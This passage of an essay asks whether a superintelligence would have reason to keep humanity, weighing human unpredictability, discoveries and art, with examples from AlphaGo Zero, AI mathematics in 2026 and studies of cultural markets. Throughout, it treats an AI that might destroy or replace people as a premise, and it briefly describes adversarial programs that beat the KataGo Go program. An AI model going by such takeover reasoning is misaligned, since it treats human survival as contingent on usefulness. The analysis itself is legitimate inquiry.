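If societies are chaotic in this way, even a superintelligence could not predict who will be president in two hundred years. But some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day ten years from now, but we can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January. People also compensate for many small disturbances. Someone who misses a bus usually takes the next one and does the same day's work. Occasionally, though, she meets her future husband because she missed the bus, and they have grandchildren who would not otherwise have existed. A forecaster may be unable to tell these cases apart that morning.

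### Defying a prediction

Better measurement wouldn't help to predict someone who knew the prediction and was determined to prove it wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that this makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. He imagines a chooser who would rather surprise the predictor than get the option she likes best. She has all the predictor's information about her and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will turn left, she discovers this and turns right. The information must therefore either contain a mistake or imply no prediction.

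People can defy a prediction once they have heard it, but a predictor can usually avoid this by keeping the prediction secret. Secrecy doesn't help in Scriven's case, because the chooser can repeat the calculation herself. Reversing the prediction doesn't help either, because she can repeat that step too and respond to whatever the predictor finally decides.

Lewis and Richardson replied the following year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointing out that the argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of the chooser's thinking, so the more she calculates, the more he must calculate, and vice versa. Suppose each can finish only by doing at least one more step than the other. If he does 1,000 steps, she needs 1,001, but then he needs 1,002, so they can't both finish. If only he finishes, his prediction can be right because she never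 finds out what it is. If only she finishes, he has to guess.

Scriven tacitly assumed that both the predictor and the chooser could finish their calculations, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe it. They accepted that for any predictor there could be a chooser who would escape it, but denied that any one chooser could escape every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time would not rescue Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time as well, and then neither would ever finish.

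I find their reply convincing, and it suggests that outwitting a superintelligence would be hard, because the superintelligence could calculate more than we could.

A person could still let chance decide, as Scriven recommends for anyone who can't reproduce the predictor's calculations. If she uses a device that depends on quantum events, even perfect knowledge of her brain won't reveal what she will do. With *n* options, the predictor will be right about one time in *n*, so having more options makes her harder to predict. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker chooses between two cities, and the defender's missiles have a 75 per cent chance of stopping the attack if they are all at the right one. If the attacker chooses at random, the defence works 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent with five possible targets. But a greater mind that wanted random numbers could get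 them without her, since, as Lewis and Richardson point out, a randomiser makes a person only as unpredictable as the randomiser itself.

Forecasts about groups sometimes still come true after they are published. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if there were no forecast, and that each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her share by a quarter of a point. The pollster should announce 58 per cent, because that forecast lowers her share by two points, to 58 per cent.

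Scriven objects that voters may react more suddenly to a forecast. A candidate might get 60 per cent of the vote if the forecast shows her losing, but only 48 per cent if it shows her winning, because 12 per cent of all voters then desert her. Any public forecast of the winner would be wrong. This mainly limits what a greater mind can announce, since it could still make the correct forecast in private.

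### Computational irreducibility and the digits of pi

Chaos makes prediction hard because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Even with an exact measurement, a process would be hard to predict if it were computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step. Eclipses have a shortcut, since an astronomer can calculate the date of one in the year 2200 without working through every day until then. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many other processes have no such shortcut, including some in which a row of black and white squares changes according to a simple rule.

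Dekan thinks human society is probably irreducible too, and concludes that a superintelligence wanting to learn as much as possible would have to keep us. He compares its model of humanity to a map, which always leaves something out. He accepts that a rough model would do for routine purposes, but says it would miss rare events, such as an unexpected invention or a change in culture. The AI would have to observe real people to learn about those.

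Irreducibility alone doesn't establish this. It means a simulation can't skip steps, but a faster computer can still take them more quickly. If a machine ran an exact simulation of society a thousand times faster than real life, it would finish a year in about nine hours. The argument is stronger if society is also chaotic, because the machine couldn't copy the starting point exactly and its simulation would drift away from what we actually did. It could then produce many possible human futures but not identify ours. This wouldn't matter to the kind of AI Alexander expects, which wants only the general principles of intelligent life.

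Dekan adds that a simulation detailed enough to predict people might contain conscious people, in which case switching it off would amount to killing them. He takes the idea from the novelist Iain M. Banks. This possibility would deter only a machine that cared about such deaths, and such a machine would already have a reason to spare us.

A reader replied to the essay with the example of pi. The only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by Dekan's reasoning an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would build ever larger computers, and could use our atoms to build them. The reader objects that the argument "proves too much" and leaves out the AI's priorities. There are endless things that a mind can learn only by running or watching them, and it can't give resources to them all.

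Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects, and that humanity is more complex than pi. He can defend the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, a measure he uses in the essay. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print any number of digits of pi, so pi is simple by this measure, and human history presumably isn't. But the argument now depends on a preference for complexity and no longer on irreducibility. Random noise also has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a record of human history of the same length, so an AI that simply wanted complexity would prefer the noise.

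Another reader suggested that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but would no longer need them once it had succeeded. Dekan doubted that it could succeed. Even if he is right, checking a simulation takes few people. The AI would need roughly 10,000 independent checks to estimate its error rate to within about one percentage point, whether the world had a million people or eight billion. It might have to repeat the checks as people changed. The need for these checks is a reason to keep a sample of humanity for as long as accurate simulations are worth having, which is much less than Dekan hoped to show.

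### What the unpredictable part is worth

Suppose that eight billion people each make a hundred choices a day between two options, and that a greater mind predicts every choice with 93 per cent confidence. Each choice would give it an average of 0.37 bits of new information, so it would learn at most about 37 gigabytes a day from all of humanity. A device producing a billion random bits a second would match that in five minutes, so our choices would have to offer the mind something besides unpredictability.

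How useful predictions of human behaviour are to a far more intelligent civilisation may depend on whether it needs to know about people in general or about one person. To plan a city's food supply, it needs only the average, which it could predict very well. To prevent sabotage, it would need to identify individuals. Suppose that one person in a million intends to damage its power stations, and that it has a test which correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of saboteurs and 99.9 per cent of everyone else. Among eight billion people, the test would catch nearly all of the 8,000 saboteurs, but it would also accuse about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each real saboteur, even if the civilisation knew almost exactly how many saboteurs there were.

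The civilisation might go on monitoring individual humans to predict sabotage, but that gives it no reason to keep them, because there would be no sabotage without them.

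## Whether a greater mind would already know what humans discover

Even if a greater mind could not predict people, it might have no use for their discoveries because it might already have made them. If it knows a proof, it doesn't need to predict which mathematician will find it next, or when. A human discovery would save it, at most, the effort of making the discovery itself. The history of science, game-playing programs and the mathematics of 2026 give some idea of how large that effort would be.

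### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both isolated oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary ideas and tools, somebody is more or less bound to make the discovery.

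Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple one, even if we know of only one discoverer. Sometimes an earlier discoverer never published, as was often the case with Henry Cavendish. Sometimes a rival was close to the same result and stopped after seeing it in print. Merton also pointed out that scientists hurry to publish, which makes sense only if they expect someone else to make the same discovery. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes a recent example, in which three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result because of a rumoured AI proof of one of the biggest problems in their field.

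Merton still thought genius mattered. He found that other people had independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, and concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take many lesser scientists. If that is right, genius mostly saves time, and a superintelligence could do alone what would otherwise take a whole civilisation.

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything discovered only once, so it can't show that single discoveries are rare. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated how many there are by imagining a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree at random. The table compares the expected result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had collected with Elinor Barber.

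| Number of independent finders | Merton and Barber's count | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is good for small numbers of finders. If the model is right, 368 of the 632 discoveries made, or 58 per cent, had a single discoverer, so Ogburn and Thomas's list is compatible with most discoveries being made only once. But this doesn't help the case for human discoveries much, because in Price's orchard an apple that only one person picked was no harder to reach than the others. With ten times as many pickers, only about one apple in 22,000 would go unpicked.

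The model has a weakness, which is that it treats every discovery as equally easy. The last row suggests that they are not, since it has 11 cases where the model predicts one. If a discovery were so hard that a civilisation like ours would produce 0.01 finders on average, ten times the effort would still leave a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A list of multiples mostly contains the easier discoveries, so it is little help in estimating how long a greater mind would take to make the hard ones.

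The discoverers also had a lot in common. Newton and Leibniz were seventeenth-century Europeans who had both studied Descartes's geometry and the same older methods for finding tangents and areas, so the fact that both found calculus doesn't show that any intelligent being would. In *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), the economist Don Patinkin argued that historians count too many multiple discoveries when they credit people who mentioned an idea only in passing. He thought that a person should count as a discoverer only if the idea was central to what that person was trying to tell people.

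### Learning Go without people

A computer program can start with no human culture, which makes it a better test of independent discovery than two Europeans who share one. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. David Silver and colleagues described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It was given the rules, began by playing at random, and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

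AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including many of the joseki, the standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries. It used some of them for a while, then dropped them for variations that human players hadn't known. Beginners learn the ladder, a chase across the board, in their first few lessons, but AlphaGo Zero did so only late in training.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human players, who drew on centuries of experience. This network started out stronger and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, became the stronger player within 24 hours.

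Some of what such programs know is new to the best human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in the same way. They searched its network for concepts typical of its own games but not of human ones, and kept those that a weaker program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on a new set of puzzles. Four players are too few to measure the benefit well, but the study shows that people already near the human limit can learn from such a program.

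Occasionally a weaker player knows something that a much stronger one doesn't. KataGo, another Go program far above human level, had a weakness in handling large groups of stones joined in a ring. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit such weaknesses, as they described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. But people learned of this weakness from a program, and a greater mind could search itself for weaknesses in the same way.

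Go is close to the best case for a mind that learns alone. The rules are short and complete, and they never change. The program can play any number of games without waiting for anything outside the computer, and the winner is always clear. A biologist has no complete list of the rules of a cell, and even a very fast thinker has to wait for cells to grow. Human records of slow experiments could save a greater mind some of that waiting, even if the people who made the records were gone.

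### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is like Go in that an AI can check its own work without asking anyone. If it writes a proof in Lean, a programming language, a computer can verify every step. But no rule determines which of the infinitely many possible theorems are worth proving.

In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a test made of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures. The conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. To solve one, an AI must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Five AIs each had $300 to spend on each problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

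That score soon looked out of date. By 29 October, people or AIs had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by a model it had not made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful paid service.

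The three-hour figure covers only the successes. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If every attempt took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems with published results. If the model spent longer on problems it couldn't solve, the true figure is higher, but it would still be very low compared with the years that people had spent on many of these problems.

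Not all of the October results are sound. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated the two that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It corrected 14 others, and its representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About a third came with formal proofs, as Konstantin Kakaes notes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

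The most famous result of the year has passed its checks so far. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude on the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

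Formal checking has gaps, however. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

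### What people still contributed

People supplied ideas as well as problems. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists asked by the company to assess the proof said in November that they were satisfied with it. The proof covers half of another prize problem, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces it to techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The other half of the problem has no such starting point, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

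Witten's remark about ten Balabans is close to Merton's account of Kelvin. The machine did sooner what more people of the same kind could have done. If his guess about the other half is right, it would suggest that human ideas still matter a great deal to these systems. Other results also owe more to people than they first seemed to. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent human papers without properly citing them.

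A year earlier, a company executive had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on the August results. Bloom replied at the time that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but humans had already solved the problems.

In work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Choosing which problem to work on may also be valuable. Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a rumour is useful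 because it suggests an expert thinks the problem has become solvable.

People also had to check that each formal statement meant what mathematicians thought it meant, as the five physicists did for Yang–Mills. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't determine from the code alone whether that statement matches the intended question.

A greater mind might need few of these contributions. It could get Balaban's techniques from his papers. A superintelligence would by definition be better than Alpöge at choosing an approach, so it would not need a person to guide it. It might still need people to tell it what a human question meant, but only if it wanted to answer human questions. The 2026 results therefore show that today's systems depend heavily on human mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence that these systems depend on humans continuing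 to do it.

AlphaGo learned from human games but AlphaGo Zero didn't need them, which is a reason to expect AI's dependence on human knowledge to shrink. But nobody has tried the same experiment with mathematics, by training an AI without showing it any human theorems to see what it proves. Even the models in Epoch AI's test could consult 476,000 human papers. Nobody knows how much of our mathematics an AI would rediscover in isolation, or how long it would take.

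### The same theorem by another route

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a long draft of a different one. He had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost twelve years without using AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he had shared the work privately months before, and that it became public hours after Alpöge's announcement. The shared date is therefore no coincidence, but the two attempts seem to have been independent. Masullo's former thesis adviser called the draft credible and said it took a completely different approach. People using AI have since found possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, so the draft may not hold up.

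If it does, the theorem will have been discovered more than once, but each method only once. Mathematicians often care more about the method. Few doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized it partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. A greater mind could know every theorem we will ever prove and still learn from how we prove them.

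New proofs of known theorems are the most promising kind of discovery for humans to offer, because each theorem may have a great many proofs and a greater mind would have no reason to have tried them all. But it could also look for more itself. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to produce two much shorter versions of Alpöge's proof, the more compact about 76,000 lines long. Shortening a proof is easier than finding a different one, so this doesn't show how good AI would be at finding new proofs.

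Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI start-up, thinks that machines already find approaches that people would miss. In November, Claude produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations have no efficient method. Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that Claude's choice of tools would never have occurred to a human mathematician. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody can check what would have occurred to the people who might have solved it later. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof on the same day. If both proofs are right, different AIs now make the same discovery independently, as people do, so one AI may well discover what another misses.

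### Whether other minds would ask our questions

All the machines so far have worked on games and problems that people chose. An alien civilisation would have chosen its own, and two essays from the same 1985 collection differ on how much its knowledge would resemble ours.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected a large overlap between human ideas and those of other intelligent minds. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, he argued that some ideas are so much simpler than any others with the same use that every developing mind will come across them. Arithmetic was his main example. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had run thousands of the simplest possible programs on a computer. Most stopped or repeated themselves, but a few counted. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes will come across counting early, and will find nothing similar that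 is nearly as simple.

Minsky's argument works best for short ideas. Suppose a mind tries every string of 0s and 1s in order of length, and an idea takes 20 digits to write down. The mind will find the idea within about two million tries. An idea that takes 100 digits could require more than 10³⁰ tries, so the mind would need guidance about where to look, and minds with different guidance could find different things. The argument makes it very likely that aliens know what 7 × 8 is, but we can infer little from it about whether they know the more specialised theorems of the twentieth century.

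The philosopher Nicholas Rescher replied to this kind of optimism in *Extraterrestrial Science*, arguing that aliens need not have the same science as us just because they live in the same universe under the same laws. Science answers questions, and a creature's questions depend on its senses, surroundings and needs. Beings whose world had no lightning or magnetic stones might never have a reason to develop a theory of electromagnetism. Even aliens' mathematics might have little to do with numbers.

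The game of Go supports both views. AlphaGo Zero found human corner sequences, called joseki, because it was playing the same game as humans. If it had learned a different game, nobody would expect it to know any joseki, however intelligent it was. So Minsky is probably right about minds that face the same problem, and Rescher is probably right about how often that happens. A civilisation that can travel between stars must have faced many of our problems in physics and engineering, which narrows what it might have missed.

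If Rescher is right, we might know things that a far greater civilisation doesn't, because it never asked. But it may never have asked because it doesn't care about the answer. It would make most of the discoveries it wanted by following its own interests, so many of those we could add would be ones it didn't want. The exceptions are discoveries whose use nobody could foresee. Greek mathematicians studied the ellipse for its own sake, and nearly two thousand years later Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. A civilisation with odd interests could be valuable because it might make discoveries like that.

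Those exceptions matter much more for aliens than for an AI built on Earth. Such an AI would already have read our questions and answers, and could keep asking the kinds of questions that interested us if that proved useful. Aliens would have to study us first, but once they had copied our libraries, they could do the same.

### Popper on future knowledge

An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to guarantee that our future discoveries will surprise everyone. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. If we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

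Suppose a scientist in 1850 tries to predict the theory of relativity. The scientist could predict that someone will improve on Newton, but that is vague and contains none of the theory. To predict the theory completely, the scientist would have to state it and the reasons for believing it, and would then have discovered it.

Popper argued that a mind, or a society of minds, can't predict its own future knowledge. His argument doesn't apply to an observer who already has that knowledge. A teacher can correctly predict that a good pupil will discover that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, although the pupil can't predict this. An alien astronomer who could already see Neptune in 1840 could have predicted that we would find it. The astronomer might not have known that we would find it in 1846, but would have learned nothing about the planet from our discovery.

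The argument does apply to whatever a greater mind doesn't yet know. If humans are going to make a discovery that it hasn't made, it can't predict the content of that discovery without making the discovery first. So it could never be certain that we had nothing left to contribute. That uncertainty alone would give it little reason to keep us, because it would have the same uncertainty about every other possible researcher, including any it could build.

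### Deutsch on what people can understand

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and claims that a person can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to the universality of computers. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks humans can use machines to add to their own speed and memory. On his view, a superintelligence would have no kind of insight that was permanently beyond us.

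The usual reply is that a machine that thinks much faster would reach an explanation first, so a human's ability to reach it eventually would be of no use to the machine. People would have a better chance of keeping up if they used computers to think faster, but the machine could use those computers too.

The Riemann proof gives some support to both sides. Nobody yet fully understands it, and reading the original at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about a year and seven months. At the same rate, the compact version would take less than three days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has also written an account of the ideas for human readers, which is 265 pages long and still incomplete. Not understanding a proof after a few weeks is no evidence that people can't understand it, and the quick progress in shortening this one favours Deutsch.

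But even if Deutsch is right that humans can explain anything explicable, we wouldn't have anything irreplaceable to offer a machine that can do the same. It could make any discovery we could, so we could only save it time.

Deutsch does give us a reason to think that humans could keep learning from a greater mind. If we were good students, we might sometimes notice things it had missed, as good students do with their teachers.

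### Reading a greater mind's papers

In June 2000, *Nature* published a one-page story by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called "Catching crumbs from the table", later reprinted as *The Evolution of Human Science*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal to which no one has submitted original research for twenty-five years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them directly between brains, leaving ordinary humans to study cryptic translations.

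In the story, human scientists have turned to interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take apart metahuman devices to find out how they work, without hoping to make better ones. Still others try to guess from a distance what a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert is for. Critics compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were available. The editor answers that the comparison would be fairer if humans were competing with metahumans, but that in an economy of abundance they are not.

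The editor's main defence is that humans may notice uses for metahuman science that metahumans overlook, because metahumans' advantages make them unaware of human concerns. The editor's example is a treatment that would gradually raise an adult human's mind to the metahuman level, which metahumans might never think to look for.

Something a little like this happened in late 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released a preprint claiming to settle how fast a computer can multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in graphics and in training AI. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that it also contained another result, which the company hadn't announced. The preprint claimed to prove that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates must grow faster than the length of the list. For decades, nobody had proved this for a problem of this kind. Zamir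 thinks this result could matter more than the one about matrices, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that OpenAI's published Lean code covers only part of the work on matrices, so the claim still needs checking. The parallel with Chiang's story isn't exact. The model included the link between the two problems in its summary, so it hadn't missed the result, but Zamir and Williams recognised how much it would matter to people in their field. A superintelligence would know the history of that field at least as well as they do, and could itself point out the result's importance if it had any reason to.

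Chiang's editor also defends human science for what it does for humans. The treatment would help people join the metahumans. The metahumans might gain some new colleagues, but no knowledge that they couldn't have found by looking. A use that only humans would think to look for is probably one that mainly humans want, so a greater mind would benefit from our finding it only if it already cared about what we want or happened to want the same thing.

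## Whether human art and variety could be had elsewhere

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, but if Shakespeare had died in childhood, nobody else would have written *Hamlet*. Art therefore seems to be something humans could offer a far more intelligent civilisation, which could make most of our discoveries for itself but would almost certainly never write our plays.

The contrast is a little unfair because it compares an idea with a text. Only Newton would have written the *Principia* word for word, and the story of a Danish prince who feigns madness to avenge his father was centuries old when Shakespeare used it. But a student who learns calculus from a modern textbook misses very little by not reading Newton, whereas someone who reads only a summary of *Hamlet* misses most of the play.

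### The odds against a second Hamlet

*Hamlet* contains about 130,000 letters. A machine that typed letters at random would have one chance in a number 184,000 digits long of producing it. A machine that used the patterns of English would do better, because earlier letters give clues to later ones. If each letter then carries about one bit of information, roughly the figure for ordinary English, the odds improve to one in a number 39,000 digits long. Thinking a million times faster would make no practical difference to these odds.

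However, the odds are about as long against any other particular text of that length, including a terrible play, so being hard to duplicate by chance doesn't make our works valuable. A greater mind that wanted *Hamlet* itself could copy the text, which takes up about 200 kilobytes, less than most phone photos. If it wanted good plays in general, it could write ones it liked better. It would need living writers only if it wanted new works and cared that a human had made them, as a collector cares whether a painting is a real Vermeer or a perfect forgery.

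A far more intelligent civilisation might not want art at all. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander argues that even an AI that only wants paperclips will study physics, because physics helps it make them. It may have no such reason to make art. If people make art mostly to impress one another, an AI without that drive might make none. Alexander also thinks music is a by-product of how human brains are built. So the human peculiarities that make our art hard to duplicate also make such a civilisation less likely to want it.

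### The same songs in separate worlds

Accident affects which works a culture adopts as well as which ones its artists create. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by letting the same small culture develop several times. Their 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

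Songs that became hits in one world often did much less well in another. Success was also more unequal than when people chose without seeing the counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which made the counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

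A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of the downloads. After a thousand listeners, every possible split between the songs is equally likely. If the listeners tossed coins instead, each song would almost always finish with between 45 and 55 per cent of the downloads. In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants saw false download counts that reversed the true ranking. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

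Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not make the hits predictable, because similar groups of people produced different hits. This is true of anything a market researcher is likely to know, but a far more intelligent mind that knew every participant's taste and the order in which they would arrive might have predicted each group's hits.

Every world in the experiments had the same 48 songs, so only their success could vary. In real life, success probably affects what artists make next, because musicians imitate hits. If so, human culture could have developed in a great many ways, and a greater mind could not tell which way it went just by reasoning about human nature. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the culture we got is better than the alternatives. Variety also may not need billions of people, since the two experiments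 produced sixteen separate histories with an average of fewer than 900 people in each.

### Logical depth

Human culture would be hard to recreate if it depended on both accident and a long development. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of such development called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer would need to produce an object from its shortest description. Bennett also allowed slightly longer descriptions, because a few extra bits may make a program run much faster.

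| Object | Shortest description | Time to unfold it |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Short |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Short |
| A table of the Moon's position every day for a century | Short: the laws of motion and a starting position | Longer |
| A record of human history | Long: physical laws, starting conditions and every accident that mattered | Presumably very long |

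The table of the Moon's positions contains no more information than the equations behind it, but it saves its owner the trouble of calculating. Bennett thought much of a message's value lies in work like this that the sender has done and the receiver need not repeat. His measure also avoids the weakness in Dekan's argument from complexity. Random noise is complex, but it is shallow because the shortest way to produce it is to print it.

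Depth is a good reason to keep a record of humanity, because a copy is as deep as the original. Suppose a planet's history would take a million years to recompute, but copying the record takes an hour. A mind that destroyed the record would need the million years and a list of all the chance events to get it back. A mind that kept the record could destroy the planet without losing any of the depth already there.

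Living people would add to the total only through what they did next. If recorded history covers 5,000 years and each year takes about equally long to compute, one more year adds 0.02 per cent. Depth also isn't valuable in itself, since the result of a long, pointless calculation is deep too.

### Stories written with AI help

Even with a complete record of human art, a greater mind might want people to make new works if its own lacked variety. Today's AI systems provide some evidence about this, although all of those discussed here learned from human work.

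In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second group could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for one story idea, and a third could ask it for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

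Readers rated stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The least inventive writers gained most, and the most inventive hardly gained. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.9 points closer to their group's average when the writer could get one AI idea, and 0.7 points closer with five. These differences are larger than they seem, because the scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points.

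Writers with access to the ideas stayed close to them, so a single source influenced nearly 200 people. A popular human teacher might have the same effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when many people share a source of ideas than about whether machines can produce varied ideas.

### Whether language models all say the same thing

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what the models write by themselves. They tested more than 70 and reported on 25 in detail, giving each model 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots and collecting 50 answers to each. To compare the answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two answers score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

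When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, while a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

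It is hard to say how unusual this is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the only comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.1 for similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

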